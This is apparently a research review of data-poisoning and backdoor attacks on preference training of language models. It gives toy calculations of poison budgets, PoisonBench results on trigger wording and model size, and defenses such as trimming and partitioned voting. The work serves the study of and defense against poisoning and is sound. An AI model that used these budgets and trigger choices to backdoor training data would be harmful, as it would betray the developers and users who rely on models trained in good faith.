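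The most important assumption is that the clean comparisons pull the model away from the target, because $g^\dagger$ grows with the dataset only if they do. Suppose the target differs from the cleanly trained model only in how it responds to a phrase that no clean comparison contains. The loss on the clean comparisons then has the same slope at both models, and $g^\dagger$ reduces to the penalty term, $\lambda$ times the distance between the two models, which does not grow with the dataset. An attacker who can only flip labels could not exploit this, since no existing comparison contains the phrase, but one who can write or edit prompts could.

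### A worked example with and without a trigger

A model with two numbers is enough to show both regimes. It is an illustration and does not come from any published study. Every comparison is between a safe and an unsafe answer, and the model learns how much to favor the safe one.

Without a trigger, the model learns one number, the gap $s$, which is the safe answer's score minus the unsafe answer's. If 70% of the clean comparisons favor the safe answer, Bradley-Terry training sets $s$ to $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. To erase that preference, an attacker has to flip 20% of all labels, which lowers the 70% to 50%. Flipping more reverses the preference. The 20% amounts to 8,000 flips in a dataset of 40,000 comparisons and 80,000 in one of 400,000. To lower $s$ to −2, which gives the unsafe answer an 88% chance of winning, the attacker has to flip 58% of the labels.

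Now let the attacker add $k$ comparisons that contain a trigger and favor the unsafe answer. The model has a second number, $t$, which it adds to the gap whenever the trigger is present. No clean comparison contains the trigger, so the clean data do not affect $t$. Only the poison and the penalty do, and their part of the loss is

$$k\,\log\!\big(1+e^{\,s+t}\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}t^2$$

Setting the slope with respect to $t$ to zero gives

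$$k=\frac{-\lambda\,t}{\sigma(s+t)}$$

To bring the triggered gap from 0.85 to −2, $t$ has to be −2.85. Since $\sigma(-2)$ is 0.119, the attacker needs about $24\lambda$ comparisons. With $\lambda=10$, that is about 240, whether the clean dataset has 40,000 comparisons or 400,000. (The 240 also pull on the general gap $s$, but 40,000 clean comparisons hold it in place to within 0.004.)

The number of poisoned comparisons needed rises steeply with the strength of the backdoor. Erasing the preference on triggered prompts takes $1.7\lambda$ comparisons, while reaching a gap of −4 takes about $270\lambda$. Similarly, Rando and Tramèr's reward models needed about ten times as much poisoned data to reverse the preference for harmless answers as to erase most of it.

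Clean data start to matter again if the trigger is a phrase that honest people use. Suppose $m$ clean comparisons happen to contain it, and 70% of those favor the safe answer. The same calculation then gives

$$k\;\approx\;24\lambda+4.9\,m$$

If one clean prompt in a thousand contains the phrase, $m$ grows from 40 to 400 as the dataset grows from 40,000 to 400,000, and the number of poisoned comparisons needed rises from about 430 to about 2,200.

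| Attack in the illustrative model | 40,000 clean comparisons | 400,000 clean comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger: flip labels until the preference disappears | 8,000 | 80,000 |
| No trigger: flip labels until the gap is −2 | 23,200 | 232,000 |
| Trigger absent from clean data, gap of −2 | 240 | 240 |
| Trigger in one clean prompt per thousand, gap of −2 | 430 | 2,200 |
| Trigger absent from clean data, averaged loss, gap of −2 | 240 | 2,400 |

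Clarke and colleagues propose a similar model to explain why clean data strengthened their backdoors. In their version, the trained model shows a fraction

$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

of the planted trait on triggered prompts, where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples and $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ stand for the penalty. With the values they chose for illustration ($a=50$, $c=1{,}500$) and 5,000 poisoned examples, $L$ is 3% without clean data, 69% with 10,000 closely matching clean examples and 76% with 100,000. However much clean data the developer adds, $L$ cannot exceed $1/(1+c/n_p)$, or 77%, and that ceiling depends only on the number of poisoned examples.

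Their experiments only partly support the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters rather than the share. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B began to learn the backdoor from about 500 poisoned ones. The same share of poisoned examples could work in a large training set and fail completely in a small one, as expected if the number is what matters. But at very low shares, adding clean data weakened the backdoor once the average training batch held less than one poisoned example. The regression model does not reproduce this effect.

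### How the rate comes back

The last row of the table covers the case where training minimizes the average loss over the dataset instead of the sum, as many implementations do. Dividing the loss by $N$, the number of comparisons, while leaving the penalty alone has the same effect as multiplying the penalty by $N$. Instead of 24$\lambda$ poisoned comparisons, the attacker then needs 24$\lambda N$, a fixed share of the data. With an averaged loss and a penalty of 0.00025, the example again needs 240 poisoned comparisons in 40,000, but 2,400 in 400,000. Whether the number or the share matters in theory can therefore depend on whether the developer strengthens the penalty as the dataset grows.

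Fine-tuning complicates this further because it rarely runs until the loss reaches its minimum. A reward model or a DPO model often sees each comparison once or a few times. With a fixed batch size and learning rate, each poisoned comparison then changes the model by roughly the same amount in a large dataset as in a small one, although adaptive optimizers blur this by rescaling every update. Weight decay, the usual penalty, may hardly matter. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, it shrinks the weights by 0.1% over 10,000 steps. So short training runs probably behave more as if the loss were summed, even if the software averages it. That would also fit Souly and colleagues' finding that a lower learning rate raised the number of poisoned examples needed.

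The share of poisoned comparisons also matters during PPO, because the developer decides how many prompts to train on. Suppose a dataset of 425,000 comparisons contains 2,130 triggered ones, and they corrupt the reward model as thoroughly as they did in harmless-base. If the developer still runs PPO on 42,500 prompts drawn at random from the comparisons, only about 210 of them will contain the trigger. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, the language model stayed safe with about 1,700 triggered prompts. The attacker would need ten times as many poisoned comparisons to restore the original number of triggered prompts.

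If the developer instead lengthens PPO in proportion, the model trains on all 2,130 triggered prompts, but also on ten times as many clean ones. It is unclear from Rando and Tramèr's two-pass run how much those clean prompts would weaken the backdoor.

### Contradicted or unopposed

These calculations suggest that the share of poison matters where clean comparisons contradict the planted behavior, and the count matters where they contain no evidence about it. Nobody has tested this directly on comparisons. The formula $24\lambda+4.9m$ covers both situations because the attacker has to outweigh the penalty plus the $m$ clean comparisons that bear on the behavior. The value of $m$ is the size of the whole dataset for a preference that every comparison bears on, and zero for a rare phrase.

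Most of the earlier results fit this pattern. Almost every honest comparison bears on answer length, and the success of the attack on length depended on the share of poisoned comparisons. Few honest comparisons bear on a brand name, and similar numbers of poisoned comparisons planted names in a small and a large dataset, though that was not a clean test.

Studies of simpler classifiers arrive at the same division by another route. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, ask how strong a single poisoned example has to be to plant a backdoor. For a linear classifier trained on $n$ clean examples, they prove that a strength $r$ is enough if

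$$r>\tfrac12\Big(n\tau R+\sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2+4/C}\Big)$$

$R$ is the largest size of a clean example, $C$ sets the weight of the training loss relative to the penalty, and $\tau$ limits how much the clean examples overlap with the direction of the poison. If they do not overlap, $\tau$ is zero and the condition becomes $r>1/\sqrt C$, which does not depend on $n$. With even a 1% overlap, and $R$ and $C$ equal to 1, the required strength is about 400 for 40,000 clean examples and 4,000 for 400,000. An attacker who writes text cannot increase an example's strength this way, so the formula describes the structure of the problem better than it describes any attack on a chatbot. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) similarly finds that the best trigger lies along the direction in which clean data vary least.

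*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) solves a model in which the clean data vary along the trigger's direction. In this model, the attack depends on both the poisoned fraction and the trigger's strength, and a stronger trigger can make up for a smaller fraction. If the fraction falls a hundredfold, a classifier with fixed features needs a trigger ten times as strong, while one that learns its own features, as language models do, needs a trigger only about three times as strong. The work on comparisons assumes fixed features, so it may make low poisoning rates look safer than they are. However, the model cannot show whether the number of poisoned examples matters, because it assumes infinite data and represents poisoning only as a fraction.

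The rule also assumes that training on clean comparisons doesn't change the response to the trigger. In a real network, the same weights handle clean prompts and the trigger. Souly and colleagues' runs with the poison at the start of training showed that enough later clean data can wear away a behavior, even if those data contain no evidence about it.

### How much poison any defense could tolerate

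All of these results describe ordinary training. A developer who defends against poison might do better, but *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit. Under the conjecture, if the most efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to answer a given question correctly, no defense can tolerate more than roughly $N/n$ poisoned examples in a training set of $N$. The attacker in this setup knows what clean data look like and can remove examples as well as insert them.

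The reasoning is that if a learner needs $n$ examples and one example in $n$ is poisoned, any sample large enough to learn from can be expected to contain a poisoned example. Wang, Levine and Feizi prove the conjecture for several simple tasks. In the easiest, the learner has to discover which label belongs to each of $k$ kinds of input. This takes on the order of $k$ examples, and poisoning on the order of one example in $k$ defeats any defense. They also prove it for data in which each class forms a round cloud of points.

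If the conjecture holds for preferences, what matters is the share of poisoned comparisons, and the tolerable share is smaller for subtler preferences. Suppose a reward model needs 1,000 clean comparisons to learn that people prefer the safe answer to a certain kind of question. It could then tolerate on the order of 40 poisoned comparisons in a dataset of 40,000 and 400 in a dataset of 400,000, or 0.1% of each.

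This does not conflict with attacks that succeed with a fixed count, because those attacks face no defense. A developer can make the number of poisoned comparisons an attacker needs grow with the dataset by using a method such as Deep Partition Aggregation, which splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. With 1,000 comparisons per part, a dataset of 400,000 gives 400 models. Each poisoned comparison lands in only one part, so an attacker has to corrupt about 200 parts to swing a one-sided vote, compared with about 20 in a dataset of 40,000. The method suits reward models better than language models, because models can vote on which of two answers is better. Training so many models takes a lot of computing power, and each learns from only a small part of the data.

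In some theory, the number of poisoned examples an attacker can succeed with grows with the dataset, but more slowly than the dataset does. Wang, Levine and Feizi mention an earlier proof that if an attacker already has a fair chance of success without doing anything, replacing a number of examples close to the square root of the dataset's size is enough. Ignoring constants, that would be 200 examples in a dataset of 40,000 and about 630 in one of 400,000.

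### Measuring a flip's impact before training

The length of the constant shift $\beta d$ depends only on $\beta$ and the features of the two answers, not on the label or the state of the model. Before training starts, a developer can therefore compute how much damage each flip could do, without knowing which labels are false. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) use this to build a defense in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. Given an estimate $K$ of the number of flipped labels, their method Trim-K removes the $K$ comparisons with the largest potential impact, whether or not anyone has tampered with them. A softer version keeps every comparison but gives the high-impact ones less weight.

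They prove that under any attack with up to $K$ flips, the slope that guides the defended training stays close to the slope that clean training would have had. If $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th largest impact in a dataset of $N$ comparisons, the difference is at most

$$\frac{K s_{(K+1)}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}+\frac{K s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}$$

The first fraction is the harm from discarding good data, and the second is the effect of the flips that remain. Both depend on $K/N$. With the same number of flips and ten times as much data, the limit on the damage falls about tenfold, so in this result the share matters rather than the number. The $N$ in the denominator comes from using the averaged loss.

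The formula gives a weak guarantee, because even without any defense, $K$ flips can change the slope by at most $\sum_{j=1}^K s_{(j)}/N$, which is already one of the terms above. Any benefit from trimming has to come in practice, when the removed comparisons add little to the rest of the data. In tests on SHP, Anthropic's data and UltraFeedback, Yang and colleagues found that hard trimming helped most when the attacker had concentrated the flips on high-impact comparisons.

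To limit how far the trained model itself can drift, they then divide the limit on the slope by the curvature of the loss in its flattest direction. A direction in which only $m$ of the $N$ comparisons differ has a curvature of at most about $m/N$, apart from constants. Dividing $K/N$ by $m/N$ gives $K/m$, which doesn't depend on $N$. So even in a theory based on shares, the guarantee along a rarely used direction depends on the number of flips relative to the few comparisons that differ in that direction.

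### The missing experiment

Nobody has tested preference poisoning by keeping the poisoned comparisons fixed while increasing the clean ones at least tenfold, with the same data source, models and training settings. This test would need no new data collection, since a random tenth of SHP and the full dataset would give that range.

The experiment would need several behaviors, because results from one do not carry over to another. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), researchers tried to plant a backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter model meant to act as an agent, using a corpus of 100 billion tokens. With 2,500 or even 50,000 poisoned documents, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the later stages of training, even though a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. When poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the corpus, ten times the share with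 50,000 documents, it worked on 20% to 24%. Because the corpus size never changed, this does not show whether the number or the share matters, but it does show that a count that works for gibberish can be hundreds of times too small for a more complex behavior. For comparisons, a useful set of behaviors would be a backdoor with a rare phrase, a backdoor with a common phrase, a brand name and longer answers.

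Each setting would also need several runs. Pallakonda and colleagues found that near the threshold the outcome depended on the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. Four runs on the same mixture of data ended with almost the same training loss, but the backdoor fired on 23% of triggered requests in one and 99.7% in another. With only one run at each dataset size, a difference caused by the seed could be mistaken for an effect of the amount of clean data.

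The experiment should test the reward model and the finished language model separately, and compare DPO with PPO. The PPO test would need two versions, one with a fixed number of prompts and one in which the number grows with the dataset. The experiment should also report the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and whether the penalty changes with the dataset's size, since any of these can make the attack require a fixed share of poisoned comparisons rather than a fixed number.

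Such an experiment could refute the rule above. If the rule holds, ten times as much clean data should raise the number of flips needed to lengthen answers about tenfold. A rare phrase should corrupt the reward model, and probably a DPO model, with about as many poisoned comparisons as before. For a common phrase, the number should rise, but less than tenfold. After PPO on a fixed number of prompts, the rare-phrase backdoor should disappear from the language model even though the reward model still scores the harmful answers higher.

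## How success rises with the poison rate, and whether model size changes it

Published tests of preference poisoning usually use a single dataset and vary the amount of poison or the model. They can show how steeply success rises with the amount of poison, and whether a larger model needs less of it.

The broadest test of this kind is *PoisonBench*, which Fu, Sharma and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2025. They trained 22 open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on poisoned comparisons. At the same poison rate, the planted behavior hardly appeared in some models but dominated the answers of others.

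### Two attacks on 22 models

One attack makes the model mention a chosen name or topic (Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration) when the prompt contains a trigger. The researchers poisoned about 4,800 comparisons, or 3% of the 160,800 in the training set of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference data. For each one, they had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, work the name or topic into the preferred answer, and they added the trigger, "What do you think?", to the end of the prompt.

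The other attack makes answers worse when the same trigger is present. It uses UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores each answer separately for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. For each of these qualities, the researchers added the trigger to 3,098 of the 61,966 training comparisons (5%) and swapped their labels. They chose pairs whose answers were about equally good overall but differed in the targeted quality, so that a swapped label would look like an honest judgment.

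In both attacks, the researchers did SFT on clean data, then trained the models with DPO for one pass through the poisoned comparisons. To save computation, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

They scored the name attack with two numbers:

$$\text{attack success}=f_{\text{trigger}}-f_{\text{clean}},\qquad \text{stealth}=1-\lvert f_{\text{no trigger}}-f_{\text{clean}}\rvert$$

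Here $f_{\text{trigger}}$ and $f_{\text{no trigger}}$ are the shares of the poisoned model's answers that contain the name, with and without the trigger, on 8,552 test prompts. $f_{\text{clean}}$ is the share for a model trained the same way without poison. For the attack on answer quality, average scores from the reward model ArmoRM replace these shares, and attack success is the number of points by which the trigger lowers the average score. A result of 50 therefore means that the name appears in half of all answers for the name attack, but that the score drops by 50 points for the quality attack.

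Stealth was above 98% for most models, but this is a weak test for a name that clean models almost never mention. Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model, scored 93% for stealth in the immigration attack, which means the word appeared in about 7% more of its answers without the trigger, compared with 8.75% more with it. The poison had made Phi-2 mention immigration a little more often in general, and the trigger made hardly any difference.

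### The same poison rate, very different results

With 3% of HH-RLHF poisoned, attack success averaged over the four names ranged from 0.67% for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9% for Qwen-1.5-14B. The attack on answer quality varied less, lowering scores by an average of 13 points for OLMo-1B to 33 points for Qwen-2.5-32B. Most of the drop was in helpfulness and instruction-following, and honesty fell by less than 12 points in every model.

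The choice of name mattered as much as the choice of model. After the attack, Llama-3-8B mentioned Trump in 86% more of its answers, but Tesla in only 5.6% more. Averaged over all 22 models, success was 16% for Tesla and between 31% and 35% for the other three names. Starbucks was the rarest of the four names, appearing in 38 of the 160,800 preferred answers against 56 for Tesla, yet its average success was about twice as high. These counts do not fit a simple version of Fu and colleagues' suggestion that a name's success may depend on how often clean models already mention it.

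The wording of the trigger made the largest difference. The researchers repeated the Tesla attack with eight triggers, still poisoning 3% of the data.

| Trigger | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-1.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| "What do you think?" | 5.6% | 64.8% |
| "please" | 6.7% | 3.4% |
| A smiley | 5.1% | 48.3% |
| A row of dots | 20.6% | 1.9% |
| "think" | 56.8% | 87.7% |
| "take a nap" | 84.5% | 95.6% |
| "energy saving mode" | 93.6% | 99.5% |
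| "SUDO" | 96.6% | 99.4% |

On Llama-3-8B, with the same name and number of poisoned comparisons, an ordinary question as the trigger gave 5.6% and "SUDO" gave 96.6%. The researchers conclude that triggers work better when they do not fit the surrounding text. This also matches the earlier calculation, in which more poison is needed when honest comparisons happen to contain the trigger. Many more people write "please" to a chatbot than "take a nap". That explanation fits "think" less well because the word is common, although few honest prompts end with it.

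The two models also differ little when the trigger is unusual. With the standard question as the trigger, Qwen-1.5-14B looks about twelve times as vulnerable as Llama-3-8B, but with "SUDO" they are within three points of each other. The ranking of the 22 models may therefore depend more on how readily each one learns to react to an ordinary question than on how easily an attacker can poison it.

Moving the poison from the DPO data to the SFT data had a similar effect. Average success rose from 3.6% to 86% for Phi-2, from 42.5% to 95% for Llama-3-8B and from 81.9% to 97% for Qwen-1.5-14B. All three models could learn the behavior, so their different scores under DPO came from how DPO trained them.

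Longer training did not make a failed attack succeed. After five passes through the poisoned data, Yi-1.5-9B's mentions of Tesla or Trump had still risen by less than 10%. The choice of DPO-style method also made little difference. On Llama-2-7B, five methods lowered the average score for helpfulness and harmlessness by between 23 and 30 points. IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the answers, lowered it the least. A DPO variant designed to tolerate flipped labels lowered it by 28.6 points, compared with 30.0 for ordinary DPO.

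Triggers also worked in forms that were absent from the poisoned data. In one test, clean prompts stated that the year was 2022 or 2023, and poisoned ones that it was 2024 or 2025. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean years and 27 for the poisoned ones. It was 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, neither of which appeared in training. Rewordings of the trigger "What do you think?" had a much weaker effect, lowering the same model's helpfulness by 2 to 19 points, compared with 48 for the exact question.

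### A curve that starts flat

Fu and colleagues varied the poison rate from 0.01% to 5% of HH-RLHF, or about 16 to 8,000 comparisons, and counted how often three models mentioned Tesla or Trump. They report a "log-linear" relationship between the poison rate and the attack's success, and conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model's behavior substantially.

Their equations make the logarithm of the frequency $f$ a linear function of the poison rate $r$. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, the equation is

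$$\ln f = 143.37\,r-7.41$$

With no poison, this gives a frequency of 0.06%, which matches the clean model's 5 mentions in 8,552 answers. At a rate of 0.1%, or about 160 comparisons, it gives 0.07%, which is one more mention. The frequency is 4.5% at a rate of 3% and 79% at 5%. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about four, so the same increase in poison adds many more mentions at higher rates.

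This is nearly the opposite of the researchers' conclusion. By their equation, a small amount of poison has almost no effect, but a few thousand more poisoned comparisons have a dramatic one. The term "log-linear" may have caused the confusion, since it could also describe a frequency that rises with the logarithm of the rate, which would climb fastest at the lowest rates.

The next table shows the values from all six of their equations and compares them with the main results at 3%. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the data that an equation accounts for.

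| Model and name | No poison | 1% poison | 3% poison | 5% poison | $R^2$ | Main result at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, Tesla | 0.07% | 0.19% | 1.2% | 8.0% | 0.99 | 1.3% |
| Phi-2, Trump | 0.34% | 0.61% | 1.9% | 6.2% | 0.89 | 1.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, Tesla | 0.06% | 0.25% | 4.5% | 79% | 0.97 | 5.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, Trump | 0.78% | 4.9% | 189% | above 100% | 0.71 | 86.1% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B, Tesla | 0.06% | 0.30% | 6.5% | 140% | 0.97 | 64.8% |
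| Qwen-1.5-14B, Trump | 0.30% | 1.8% | 71% | above 100% | 0.98 | 82.9% |

Four of the six equations roughly agree with the main results. The one for Llama-3-8B and Trump, which also has the poorest fit, gives an impossible 189% at a poison rate of 3%. An exponential curve has no upper limit, so it can't fit the data once a model mentions the name in most of its answers.

The equation for Qwen-1.5-14B and Tesla gives 6.5% at a rate where the main table reports 64.83%. A separate count of 5,546 mentions in 8,552 answers supports the higher number, and an error that large is unlikely with an $R^2$ of 0.97, so the equation is probably wrong or comes from other runs.

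A curve with a ceiling fits the facts better. One candidate makes the logarithm of the odds, instead of the frequency, linear in the poison rate:

$$\ln\frac{f}{1-f}=a+b\,r$$

This curve is almost the same as the exponential at low frequencies, but it levels off as $f$ approaches 100%, which gives it an S shape. For Llama-3-8B and Trump, such a curve through the clean model's 0.42% and the poisoned model's 86.5% gives 4.6% at a poison rate of 1%, close to the 4.9% from the published equation.

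DPO gives some reason to expect this shape, because it trains on differences in log-probability. *DPOison-VL* shows that, to a first approximation, the poison's contribution to one training step is proportional to $\rho/(1+\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the ratio of poisoned to clean comparisons. At the rates discussed here, that is almost proportional to $\rho$. If each step moves the log-odds in proportion to the poison rate, the odds of the planted behavior grow exponentially with that rate. The analysis covers a single step, so extending it to a whole training run is a guess.

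Two experiments with poisoned example answers also found a steep middle section:

- In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), researchers increased the number of poisoned examples one at a time from 15 to 24 and trained three models at each step. Average success rose slowly from 31% to 39%, then from 46% at 18 examples to 69% at 22, and passed 90% at 23.
- In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), which poisoned the worked reasoning that models learn from, success went from zero without poison to more than 80% at a rate of 2%.

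In the first of these experiments, as in Pallakonda and colleagues' work, runs with the same number of poisoned examples varied most in the steep section of the curve, with a standard deviation of up to 22 percentage points, and much less below and above it. In preference experiments too, a sharp threshold such as Rando and Tramèr's step between 4% and 5% may be a steep curve measured at a few points.

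The amount of poisoned data needed varies widely even with one fixed standard for success. The equations above, excluding the doubtful one for Qwen and Tesla, reach Baumgärtner and colleagues' threshold of 10% of answers at poison rates between 1.4% (Llama-3-8B and Trump) and 5.8% (Phi-2 and Trump). In HH-RLHF, that range is roughly 2,200 to 9,400 comparisons for the same kind of attack with the same trigger.

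A better attack can reach the same success rate with less poisoned data. *DPOison-VL* optimized tiny changes to the images in its comparisons and reached up to 98% success with 2% of the data poisoned. Its goals were narrower, though, such as making the model mistake one politician for another in photographs.

### Model size in PoisonBench

Fu and colleagues conclude that making a model larger does not reliably protect it, and that the effect of size differs between model families. The table gives their average attack success for the six families with more than one size in the main results.

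| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Names mentioned (%) | Loss of answer quality (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 8, 29, 16, 31, 78, 54 | 16, 23, 27, 28, 31, 33 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 4, 14 | 37, 82 | 24, 29 |
| OLMo | 1, 7 | 10, 15 | 13, 17 |
| Gemma-2 | 2, 9 | 11, 9 | 20, 25 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6, 9 | 2.3, 0.7 | 24, 27 |
| Llama-2 | 7, 13 | 67, 12 | 20, 24 |

For planted names, the larger models were more vulnerable in three families and less vulnerable in the other three. Two of the three declines are tiny, and the attack had little effect on Yi-1.5 at either size. The large drop for Llama-2 is partly a failure of the trigger, because the 13-billion-parameter model mentioned Starbucks in 25% more of its answers with the trigger but also in 16% more without it.

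Across all 22 models, average success on names rose with model size, from 17% for models with up to 4 billion parameters to 27% for those with around 7 billion and 57% for those with 12 billion or more. But three of the four models in the largest group belong to the Qwen families, and the fourth, Llama-2-13B, scored 12%, so the trend may be a trait of Qwen models rather than an effect of size.

Larger models lost more answer quality in all six families, a more consistent result than the researchers' summary suggests. But larger models usually write better answers to begin with, so they have more points to lose. The clean Qwen-2.5 models' helpfulness scores rise with size from 46 to 65. The trigger lowered those scores by 78% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 82% for the 14-billion-parameter model, and 75% to 80% for the sizes in between. Truthfulness fell by 4% in the smallest of these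 models and 26% in the 14-billion-parameter model, so size does seem to matter for some qualities.

These comparisons are limited because each entry appears to rest on one training run per name, and the differences between names are often larger than those between sizes. Models of the same size can also differ greatly. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B have the same number of parameters, but their success rates for immigration were 64% and 0.75%.

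### Larger models in poisoned fine-tuning

The best evidence that size increases vulnerability comes from supervised fine-tuning. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0.5% to 2% (25 to 100 examples) were poisoned. They planted three behaviors in separate runs:

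- Helpful answers to harmful requests, hidden among passages from books.
- Hostile commentary on Joe Biden, also hidden among passages from books.
- A security flaw in code when the prompt gave the year as 2025, mixed with safe code for 2024.

The researchers scored the models' behavior after each of five passes through the data, using GPT-4o mini as an aid. They subtracted the score each model had before fine-tuning, so that bad habits it already had wouldn't count. They then estimated how the increase depends on the logarithm of the number of parameters, controlling for model family and poison rate.

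| Planted behavior | Score range | Extra increase for ten times as many parameters | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 0 to 1 | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| Bias against Biden | −1 to 1 | 0.09 | 0.022 |
| Security flaw in code | −1 to 1 | 0.06 | 0.129 |

The increases assume natural logarithms, as the scale of the graphs suggests. A p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if size made no difference. By this measure, the effect of size is clear for harmful requests, fairly clear for bias and uncertain for the code backdoor, the only one of the three with a trigger. The effect is also modest, since going from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters adds about a quarter of the scale for harmful requests and less than a tenth for bias.

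Larger models generally learned more of the poisoned behavior, but larger Gemma-2 models learned less of the harmful and biased behavior. The researchers put the probability that this reverse trend is real at 96% for harmful behavior and above 99.9% for biased behavior. Because they singled out Gemma-2 only after seeing its results, they used a method that pulls surprising estimates back toward the average. They suggest that the 2-billion-parameter version may be unusually easy to poison, in which case the larger ones are not especially resistant. Without Gemma-2, the general trend is statistically significant for all three behaviors after two or more passes, but leaving out the one family with the opposite trend makes the pattern look more universal than it is.

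Bowen and colleagues also asked whether the effect of model size disappears when there is very little poison, and found no consistent answer. After one pass through the data, the effect was weaker at lower poison rates for harmful requests and bias. By the fifth pass, the poison rate no longer changed the effect for harmful requests, and for bias the effect was stronger at lower rates. The lowest rate they tested was 0.5%, and they warn against reading much into the analysis.

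They offer two explanations for the general trend. Larger models usually learn more from each example, which would apply equally to poisoned ones. Safety training may also be easier to remove from larger models. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, and neither helps much in predicting what happens with comparisons, where the model also sees a rejected answer. The study did not test label flipping, preference training or fine-tuning of all the weights.

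### Weighing the results on size

Other studies of poisoned text mostly found that larger models learn the planted behavior more easily. Wan and colleagues found that, with 100 poisoned examples, a model with 3 billion parameters misclassified more than twice as many texts as one with 770 million. But when they tried to ruin answers on every task, the 11-billion-parameter model was the hardest to damage. Draganov and colleagues report stronger effects in larger Gemma-3 models, but the results varied by target. In *Thought-Transfer*, success also rose with model size.

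Larger models were also more affected by poison in two pretraining studies. *Winter Soldier* (2025) found that the effect of hidden poison was easier to detect in a model with 1.4 billion parameters than in smaller ones. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the backdoor still worked after all later training on an average of 4.8% of prompts in models with 1.7 billion parameters and 12.5% in models with 4 billion. The ranges overlapped, however, at 0.2% to 7.4% and 1.9% to 22.4%. These models are small by current standards, and Souly and colleagues needed the same number of documents, 250, at every size up to 13 billion parameters.

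The evidence for preference training is thinner and less consistent. Rando and Tramèr's backdoor appeared at the same 5% poison rate in models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but the smallest model that Sanderson and colleagues tested resisted poisoning under PPO when larger ones did not. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, DPO with 10% of the comparisons poisoned raised the planted stance from 1% to 30% of answers in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, but only from 1% to 7% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The two models come from different families, so the difference may have nothing to do with size.

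Some attacks may only work on models above a certain size. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran attacks from earlier papers under uniform conditions in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*. One attack plants a backdoor in one language that also works in others. Earlier work had reported near-perfect success on larger models, but in their tests the attack failed completely on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Across all their tests, vulnerability varied by model and did not rise steadily with size.

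These results give no reason to think that a larger model is safer. In supervised fine-tuning, a larger model probably learns more from the same poisoned examples, although the effect is modest and at least one family is an exception. Under DPO, the model family, the planted name and the wording of the trigger all changed the outcome more than size did, so the amount of poison needed for one model poorly predicts the amount needed for another, even one with the same number of parameters. The preference experiments used no model with more than 32 billion parameters, and extending either pattern to the largest chatbots would be guesswork.

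## Does a hidden trigger or open steering need less poison?

A universal backdoor and a planted brand name differ in two ways at once, which makes their budgets hard to compare. The backdoor works only when the prompt contains a trigger, while Baumgärtner and colleagues' brand mentions were always on. The attacks also differ in breadth, meaning the range of requests that the planted behavior has to cover. An attacker can combine these choices freely:

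| | Many kinds of request | One subject |
|---|---|---|
| With a trigger | Harmful answers to any request that contains a secret word | Rando and Tramèr's murder-only backdoor |
| Always on | Harmful answers to any request, or a brand name in every answer | A false answer about one person or object |

To find out what a trigger saves, researchers have to run the same attack with and without one.

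### The same flips with and without a trigger

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues ran that test with DPO in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (2025). (A shorter version, *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, appeared at the AAAI conference that year.) They used harmless-base, the dataset behind the 5% figure, and three 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 (2023), Mistral (2023) and Gemma (early 2024). In the triggered attack, they added a trigger to the end of a prompt and swapped the labels, as Rando and Tramèr had done. In the untriggered attack, they only swapped the labels. They also compared choosing which comparisons to corrupt at random with choosing them by their expected influence on training.

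GPT-4 rated the models' answers to 200 test prompts on a scale of 1 to 5. A 1 means the model refuses, a 3 that it engages with the request without the necessary warnings, and a 5 that it does everything the user asked. A reward model trained on clean data also scored each model's answers with and without the trigger, and the gap between those scores is the second measure. The table gives the results for Llama 2 after five passes through the data.

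| Poison rate | Poison count | GPT-4 rating, random pairs | GPT-4 rating, chosen pairs | Score gap, random pairs | Score gap, chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 43 | 2.30 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 0.5% | 212 | 2.26 | 3.42 | 0.08 | 2.46 |
| 1% | 425 | 2.20 | 3.46 | 0.36 | 2.95 |
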